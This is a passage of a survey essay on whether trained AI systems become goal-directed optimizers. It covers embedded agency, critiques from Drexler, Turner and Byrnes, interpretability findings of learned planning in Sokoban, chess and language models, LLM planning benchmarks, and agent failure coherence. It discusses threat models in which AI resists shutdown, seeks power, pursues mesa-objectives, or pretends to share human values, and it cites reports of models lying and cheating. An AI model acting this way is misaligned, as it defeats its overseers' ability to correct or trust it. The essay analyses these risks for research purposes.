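This is right, but it rules out very little. The architecture claim requires a search for actions that score well, not for the best one. The planner FF showed how useful such a search can be. It used a reasonably short relaxed plan because finding the shortest was too hard. An agent can also be dangerous without optimizing perfectly. Grace thinks that people may not be very far along the range, and that they already resemble utility maximizers enough to be alarming.

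The claim about behaviour becomes weaker, because an approximate maximizer will miss some of the opportunities to serve its objective that a perfect one would take. This makes it harder to forecast that a system will stop people from switching it off, since that is one particular opportunity and the system might miss it.

An approximate optimizer will not necessarily get closer to the ideal over time. Grace argued in 2021 that wasteful preferences give a system a reason to change, but now adds that the change may not help. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and starts valuing them equally, its preferences still run in a circle, from apples to bananas to oranges and pears and back to apples. Grace suspects that such failed repairs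 are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know.

### An agent smaller than its world

Intractability is usually a matter of degree, since a faster computer or a cruder method can help. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that optimizers in the real world also face problems of a different kind. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy cannot do this with her world. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, an exact model of it would have to include an exact model of Emmy, and an agent can't fit inside its own head. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked.)

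The best theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but Demski and Garrabrant don't count that as an objection, because theorists study an ideal to understand things that also matter in practical systems. They object that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on, so it doesn't face some of the problems that Emmy does.

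One of these is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, but the agent's own program is part of what it reasons about:

1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
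2. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5.
3. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true, and the agent would not be taking the $10.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.
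6. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves P and takes the $5.

More thinking makes this problem worse, because the agent knows its own program well enough to work out which action it will take, and it then draws absurd conclusions about the action it won't take.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) formally tests the obvious repair to AIXI, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. The paper shows that even in a trivial world where each observation copies the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions for which the agent's predictor never reliably assigns the copy a probability near one. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to one solves the problem for worlds without chance. A more elaborate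 version, reflective AIXI, can reason about agents like itself by consulting an imaginary oracle that answers at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. But it still assumes unlimited computing power.

These results count against the ideal more than against the optimizer model. People are embedded in their world too, and they take the $10. No practical planner has had this problem either, because planners like STRIPS model the robot's position and surroundings, not the program that chooses its actions. The five-and-ten problem does show that the architecture claim leaves out a difficulty, since a system that compares actions needs some way to evaluate the ones it won't take, but it doesn't show that approximate methods must fail.

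### Unpredictability

A fixed sequence of actions can fail if a door is closed, but the optimizer model lets the agent choose among policies, including ones that can handle a closed door.

The critics' remedy makes the behaviour claim easier to support. Suppose someone goes to fetch a pen from the kitchen, finds the door closed, tries another door, and then stops because there is a pen on a nearby desk. An observer can tell from these changes that they wanted a pen. A machine that performs a fixed list of movements gives much less evidence of a goal, because it would make the same movements whether or not they led to a pen. Agre and Chapman wanted agents that use opportunities nobody had listed in advance, and an agent that is good at this is also more likely to find the lever.

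Unpredictability can also make general resources more valuable. A driver who can't predict which tires will go flat has a reason to carry extra spares. Money, time and computing power are likewise useful to an agent because it can't foresee what it will need. To that extent, the unpredictability objection to long plans supports the argument for instrumental convergence.

The difficulty of predicting people also limits the argument that such a system would seek power. Taking power from people would take a long time, and a failed attempt may be impossible to repeat. A system that can't predict how people will respond may do better by not trying. Closed-loop control helps only with mistakes that the system can correct, and it couldn't rescue the stranded cars in the Tireworld planning problems.

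### Too much detail

Agre found the X-ray department after his doctor gave him that goal and almost no plan. A goal can be short even when every plan for reaching it would be long, so the objection that plans need too much detail does not count against objectives in general.

But people often put detail back in when they specify an objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a designer who wants a robot to fetch pens might give it points for entering the kitchen, because the pens are there. A robot that maximizes its points will walk past a pen on a desk outside the kitchen, and may go in and out of the kitchen all day. The designer has written a step of a plan into the goal. A replanning agent can drop a step that is no longer useful,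 but an optimizer has no reason to drop part of its objective.

A similar difficulty arises with everything people want but forget to mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one could ruin the result. Without a value for avoiding boredom, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write from memory, like a child who draws a face without a nose. Image generators, which learn from examples, almost never leave out noses.

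This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can convey values in enough detail, but it doesn't show that a system would act on the values it had learned about. Grace accepts that the argument fails if training produces a system that understands human values and only pretends to share them.

### Symbols and things

An objective, like a plan, uses symbols that have to be connected to things in the world. A formula may reward a system for every diamond it makes and penalize it for every human it harms, but something still has to determine what counts as a diamond or a human.

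The gap can also reopen after someone has closed it. Suppose a system's world model consists of everyday objects, and its objective counts the diamonds among them. The system then learns chemistry and adopts a better model made of atoms, which has no entry for diamonds. It now needs a rule for which arrangements of carbon atoms count as diamonds, and the old objective doesn't settle whether to include a badly flawed crystal or a film a few atoms thick.

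Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis and relate it to the older problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols connect to the world. They suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, alongside tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when physicists change their minds about what tables are made of. A machine would need a similar way to keep its models at different levels consistent with each other, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem.

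Pengi's markers can link a representation to a bee on the screen, but they don't help with an objective about all humans, because the system will never perceive most of them.

Training can create links that nobody has to write, but it doesn't correct them all equally. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a network that can't recognize doors will bump into walls and score badly, so training will improve its recognition. A network that pursues red things rather than doors will score perfectly as long as every door is red. Training therefore corrects the links a system needs to act competently, but it corrects the link between the goal and the world only when some training case distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives.

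For this reason the fourth objection matters more for optimizers than for the planners that prompted it. When Shakey's symbols did not match its surroundings, the robot usually failed at its task. A trained system could have an excellent world model and still pursue something other than what its designers meant by "diamond". This possibility undermines the further assumption that a system's behaviour will serve the objective people write down. It does not refute any of the three claims about goal-directed systems, since a system can search for ways to satisfy a badly defined objective.

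### Services instead of agents

Some critics within alignment research doubt that advanced AI will be a single agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that researchers borrowed the rational agent from an idealized model of human decision makers, and that it fits current AI development badly. Drexler expects developers to produce a growing range of services, each performing a limited task. A translation system could have superhuman skill and broad knowledge of the world but only translate. One service would be developing new services, so the range could eventually cover everything people want done. Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not itself maximize any utility function. The robot Herbert was a simple example of capable behaviour from parts with no central agent.

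Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a powerful service is hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing the reply, for example, Ngo had to keep and constantly update an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is not obvious how one service could pass such an impression to another. Training a whole system at once also tends to work better than connecting human-designed modules. And if a company's executives can no longer improve on their AI systems' decisions, the company has a reason to remove the executives and give the combined system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

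Agre and Chapman's doubts about dividing complex activities into subplans support Ngo here, since services with fixed boundaries face the same difficulty. This is evidence that the unified system would be hard to break into safe pieces, but not that it would have dangerous goals.

Drexler's later essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) addresses the pressure claim. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so every animal ability developed in service of survival. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for performance on tasks, and no system has to preserve itself to pass on its design. Drexler compares this selection to breeding dogs and cattle, and expects it to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

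Such a system could still make plans. Drexler suggests that some models should propose plans, others criticize them, people choose one, and further systems carry out limited parts of it. Plans would be "information artifacts, not commitments". This is the opposite of Bratman's view that plans are useful because they commit the planner. It is closer to plan-as-communication, since someone other than the planner has to decide what to do with the plan.

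The comparison with evolution is a good reason not to expect a basic drive to survive, but it doesn't affect Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because they derived self-protection from whatever other goals a system has. Drexler answers that their argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, a condition he says many writers forget. He is right, so the dispute is about whether developers will build or train such systems. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, certain designs and economic pressure could all lead to them, and calls these contingent risks that developers can address. Ngo had asked six years earlier whether developers would do so when unified agents are more profitable.

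### Trained reflexes

Turner, who had helped prove the theorem about power-seeking, also came to doubt the frame behind it, objective maximization, in which a system surveys the outcomes it could bring about and uses a rule to pick the best. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner called this an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want from a transformative AI system.

Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems are not normally trying to get reward. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains that in common forms of reinforcement learning, reward is used to update a network's parameters, and this does not make it the network's goal. If a robot is rewarded each time it puts a cup in the dishwasher, the update strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing cups and reaching for the door. The robot does not need any representation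 of reward for this to work. Drexler similarly says that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it often.

On this view, training might produce many competing reflexes that depend on the situation. Grace imagines a household robot with a huge number of rules, such as one for moving north when in the hallway. The robot could keep a house tidy without ever looking for strange new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. It would be much like Pengi, except that training could supply its rules.

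Turner is right that we can't conclude a system wants reward just because reward shaped it, any more than we can conclude that people want to maximize their number of descendants. But the robot might still come to pursue clean kitchens, and a goal other than reward can be dangerous. The argument also doesn't rule out that some trained systems will pursue reward, which has to be tested by experiment.

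Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two replies to the picture of AI as a bundle of reflexes. First, they argue that a training method determines how a network's parameters change, not what the network computes, so a network trained without an explicit planner may still learn to plan internally. They expect very capable systems to plan this way because planning works in so many situations. Second, they argue that even reflexes might lead a system to seek power, because training keeps reflexes that are useful.

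The reply about planning is the more convincing of the two. Ginsberg had made much the same point about unfamiliar problems, for which nobody can prepare a response in advance. A reflex for gathering resources could develop in a game that rewards it, but there is little reason to expect the same reflex to produce a competent response to an unfamiliar attempt at shutdown. A competent response requires a system that can work out what to do in the new situation.

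### Byrnes on ruthless goals

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks trained systems will eventually fit the optimizer model much better than language models do. His argument in *Foom & Doom 2* starts with where a system gets its competence. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, then turns those predictions directly into its own output. So when it produces a skilful answer, it does so mainly because a person would have written something similar.

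Byrnes illustrates this with invented but plausible numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After learning from human text, the probability might be 0.1%. Training on people's ratings might raise it to 1%, and training that rewards answers a computer can check might raise it to 30%. In this example, learning from text multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by 300. A network that learns by imitating people also picks up their habits, including considerate ones.

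Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to work more like a brain, with a learned world model, plans, and desires that come from a reward function. Such a system would not automatically imitate people. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing gets people ice cream, but it would want to queue only if it already wanted ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A machine without those drives would treat people as another complicated mechanism to exploit, and would behave well only as long as that served its goals. Because programmers write reward functions in code, an error in one would also bring back the old problem of a machine that satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent.

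Byrnes knows of no working way to write a reward function that makes kindness valuable for its own sake, but doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The argument also applies in part to language models. The more of their competence comes from rewards for success, the less their human origins should reassure anyone. Byrnes cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

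Byrnes and Drexler disagree mainly about reward. Drexler expects it to favour systems that serve people, and Byrnes expects it to favour whatever succeeds. Byrnes considers imitation the main reason that language models are mostly nice, while Drexler sees it as a way for them to pick up the human pursuit of survival and power, which selection for useful work would not produce by itself. Both may be right about imitation, since human writing contains both kindness and ambition.

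Byrnes's forecast of a new kind of AI is the most uncertain part of his case, since nobody has built one. He argues more convincingly that if a system's competence comes from searching for whatever earns reward, evidence about systems that imitate people is a poor guide to how it will behave. Byrnes therefore makes both the architecture claim and the pressure claim, but only about systems that search for reward in this way.

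### Planners had authors

A large weakness of the comparison between planners and optimizers is that people wrote the planners, while training produces the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Some early planners could learn in limited ways. SRI's robot could save a plan in a general form and reuse it, and Agre and Chapman mention planners that worked from past cases. But a person still supplied the operators, the symbols and the goal.

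The history of planning is weak evidence about what trained systems can do, because some of the planners' troubles came from having to be written by hand. Their programmers could not foresee every effect of an action or write down everything that makes a suitcase recognizable. A network trained on millions of images can recognize a suitcase without anyone writing the rule. The critics' machines were also written by hand. Pengi was limited to the arrangements that two people had thought of, and a trained collection of reflexes could cover far more.

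The difference between planners and trained networks is less reassuring when it comes to goals. People could read a planner's goal and change it, and engineers could see which part of a failed design was at fault. Nobody can read a trained network's objective from its parameters, or even confirm by inspection that it has one.

The critics and the alignment researchers also made different kinds of claim. Chapman claimed that activity does not require plans, and one working program without them, such as Pengi, is enough to support that. The alignment researchers' pressure claim is about what training tends to produce. Neither Pengi nor a videotape of people using a photocopier can refute it, because the evidence has to come from networks that nobody designed to plan.

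## Planning found inside trained networks, 2019 to 2026

Much of the evidence about such networks comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Kirsh argued that an agent can do without looking ahead only if moves that look right never do irreversible harm, but in Sokoban they often do. In the worst case, Sokoban is as hard as the propositional STRIPS planning that Bylander analysed.

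### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it collects, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Their best network carried a memory from one move to the next and ran its three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%.

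Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more computation time, and their network did all three. When they gave it extra computation before its first move, it solved considerably more levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, later found that a network of this type gets extra computation on its own by pacing in cycles at the start of a level. The pacing uses up moves while the network's internal plan improves, and training rewards the pacing.

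A large enough stock of reflexes might produce similar behaviour, however, so other researchers looked inside.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Their definition omits the usual requirement of an explicit world model.

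The researchers guessed that a Sokoban plan might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, each with "never" as a possible value. They trained probes to predict these facts from only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Across the whole board, their predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

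A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, in which the player normally takes the short one. Then they edited the network's activity as it played:

1. On squares along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never".
2. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it.

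With these edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Probes also showed the network's plan shifting to the long route, most of which the researchers had not marked.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a plan that controls its behaviour. The evidence that it searches for that plan is less direct. The decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. The plans also became more accurate when the network had more time before moving.

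### A search written in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this type makes its plans. It stores them in channels, which are grids of numbers that match the board. A high number in one channel means, for example, that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

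1. It marks the beginnings of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase part of it, so that another path can emerge.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This is a search, and the weights that extend the paths contain part of a world model, because they encode where each move takes a box. To check their explanation, the researchers made those weights 1.4 times as strong. The network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 board.

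Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no example of one that had arisen by accident. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a path as the value the network assigns to it. The reward in training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path does not depend on its length. The network usually chooses short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The standard it learned therefore differs from the reward, though the difference is harmless.

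The network is good evidence for the architecture claim, but its objective is much less distinct than the goal formula in STRIPS. The objective is built into the weights that start paths at targets and stop them at walls, and nobody has found a separate goal that could be swapped for another. The search also covers only movements on a grid, so there is no reason to think the network would handle a new lever any better than Pengi would.

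The Sokoban result is also evidence for the pressure claim, since training for success produced a search that nobody had programmed. The conditions favoured planning, because players who don't look ahead do badly at Sokoban and the network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

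### A chess network that overrules its own look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a trained network with a conventional tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while choosing the knight's.

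To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered position into the original one. For the square where the rook would land, the effect was typically enough to reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For almost all other squares, the effect was much smaller. They also trained a probe that predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy before White had made the first, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network.

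Jenner and colleagues had therefore found that the network represents a future move and that this representation influences its present one. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which a search would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

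This network is weaker evidence for the pressure claim than the Sokoban networks are. It learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training rewarded it for matching a planner's output.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network does not always play the move its look-ahead finds. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. In 97% of cases, its estimate of who was winning favoured the move it had not played.

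The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play, sensible in most positions, was overriding the look-ahead. When they pushed the network's activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is a warning about the architecture claim, because a researcher who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the network's moves would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

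### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a couplet about a carrot in which "grab it" rhymes with "starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense as well as rhyme. Anthropic's researchers initially guessed that the model wrote the second line word by word, with little forethought until it reached the rhyme.

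Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found otherwise in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing one of these features and activating another changed the last word of the second line, but only if the researchers did it at the line break.

The model had represented a word to aim for, and that word influenced what it wrote. The target word is more like the Trukese navigator's destination than the European's charted course, because the experiment did not find that the model had chosen the intervening words in advance. It also did not find that the model had searched through possible lines.

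Later studies suggest that such planning varies between models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models in more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information when it wrote the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by adding a signal to their internal activity. Both results could be right, because a model may respond to an added signal without normally relying on one of its own.

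*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". Some models passed in simple cases like this. With couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

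### What success at long tasks implies

All of these studies examine particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about any agent that is good enough at enough different goals, regardless of its internal structure.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state and does not choose its actions at random. Its goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and the goal's depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

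The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens with probability p each time the robot pushes it. An observer who wants to know p gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press a red button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most r times.
- Press a blue button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than r times.

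The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its choice of button is in effect a bet. If p is 0.7, a robot that always makes the better bet presses blue for every r up to 69 and red from 70 onwards. The observer tries each value of r, sees where the robot switches, and concludes that p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a world model.

An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

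|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with probability one half, the error is at most about 0.075 at a goal depth of 101 and 0.024 at a goal depth of 1,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to their probability.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. To open a door at the next attempt, a robot needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not that pushing works 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally for all goals of this immediate kind without its choices revealing the probabilities.

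The paper presents its result as an answer to Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model. The result counts against the slogan as a recipe for general intelligence, because looking at the world does not tell an agent what would happen after a long series of actions. Brooks's robots are consistent with the result, since Herbert had only one task and Toto, which could go to a chosen destination, stored a map.

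The assumption that every state is reachable from every other excludes Sokoban, where a box can get stuck for good, and any world in which somebody can permanently switch the agent off. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly see. This version also requires agents to succeed at far fewer goals, but it keeps the assumption about reachable states.

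"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. If an enormous table stored the right action for every goal and every history, like a larger version of the universal plans that Ginsberg criticized, an observer could recover a world model by querying it about bets, even though the table predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore does not establish the architecture claim, but it does suggest that if training produces broad competence at long tasks, it also produces the knowledge a planner would need.

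### Language models on competition tasks

Language models can also plan in writing, by reasoning at length before they answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that they can now reliably solve at least simple planning problems. Several earlier studies had concluded that they could not reliably solve even these.

The test used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 from each of eight domains in the 2023 planning competition. The hardest were far larger than those in earlier tests of language models, with up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of over 1,000 steps. Each language model received the same formal files as the classical planners, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes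 and 8 gibibytes of memory per task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, which won the competition in 2008 and 2011, solved 204. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name in the files with a random string, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. This change removes clues that a language model might use but makes no difference to a classical planner.

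| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
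| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The model did better than the planner in four domains and worse in the other four, so a different selection of domains could have reversed the overall ranking. It was weaker than the planner at Sokoban and much weaker at Rovers.

Even with the names scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure in its written reasoning, but never the other four types of problem. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, so remembering familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success.

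Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, or none with scrambled names. GPT-5 solved 205, or 152 with scrambled names, and one of its plans had 1,729 steps. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores show how quickly the ability appeared but not its present limit.

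A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds, while language models need large clusters of specialized chips and use orders of magnitude more energy. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the test, needs over 1,000 gibibytes of memory to run. Classical planners also remain far better at finding the shortest possible plan.

These results support the pressure claim in one respect, since developers trained the models to reason without giving them a planning algorithm. The results are not evidence of a fixed objective, because each goal came from the prompt. The prompt also supplied a complete and correct world model, which an agent in an office or a kitchen would not have.

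The written reasoning mixed general problem-solving with methods for particular domains. With blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved everything to the table and built the towers from the bottom up, a quick method that general planners lack. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) used this kind of knowledge more cheaply by having an older model, GPT-4o, write a small planning program for each of eight domains, test it on sample tasks, and improve it over many rounds. The finished programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, against 0.93 for the best general planners. Each program cost $1.82 on average to produce and solved a new task in about half a second without calling the language model again.

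## How language-model agents fail and what that means for threat models, 2023 to 2026

Most language-model agents work without the complete description of the world that the competition files supplied. An agent that repairs a company's software, for example, has to inspect the software to find out what it contains.

### Observing, reasoning and acting in a loop

The usual design is a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a program prints the wrong date in leap years, and someone asks an agent to fix it:

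1. The model reads the request and writes a few sentences about where the fault might be.
2. It writes a command, such as a search for the word "leap" in the code.
3. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads.
4. The model reads the text again, reasons about the new output, and writes another command.
5. The loop continues until the model declares the job finished or reaches a limit on time or messages.

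This is closed-loop control, since each command can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. On longer jobs, many agents also keep a written plan, typically a list of tasks in a file. They reread it as they work, tick off finished tasks, and revise it when something unexpected happens.

Such a plan is much closer to plan-as-communication than to plan-as-program. An entry like "correct the leap-year rule" does not determine a single command, so the model has to work out which lines of code it refers to, much as Agre's three walkers had to work out which hill he meant. Agre and Chapman thought Pengi would have to understand something like ordinary language before it could use a plan of this kind, and language models now have that ability. An agent has usually written its plan itself, but it may later have to read it the way a newcomer reads somebody else's directions. On a long job the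 text can outgrow what the model can read at once, and some agents then replace the older parts with a summary.

The loop also resembles the three-layer designs of the 1990s, with tools such as search programs as the bottom layer, but one network serves as both planner and sequencer. Remote Agent's planner worked from a detailed model of the spacecraft, and PLANEX had a table of conditions that showed when to replan. A language-model agent has neither unless its developers add them, so it relies on the network to judge whether the plan still makes sense. That judgement can differ between runs because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. Two runs of an agent on the same task may differ at the first command and diverge further after that.

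### Failing the same way twice

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this variation to study how AI systems fail. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while the failures of a system with no stable goal should scatter. The researchers gave models each task about 30 times or more and divided the error into two parts:

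error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent.

In the coding tasks, each result is a list of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the repaired software works. A test counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Three imaginary agents facing two tests would score as follows:

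| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Skilled | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The steady and erratic agents fail equally often, but the steady one always fails test 2. For pass-or-fail tests like these, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again. That chance is high for the skilled agent, so an agent can have high error-incoherence and still make very few errors. The measure also depends only on results, so the Trukese navigator could take a different course on every voyage without scoring as incoherent, provided he reached the island.

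The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing 500 software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

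On all these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly less incoherent, except with Sonnet 4.

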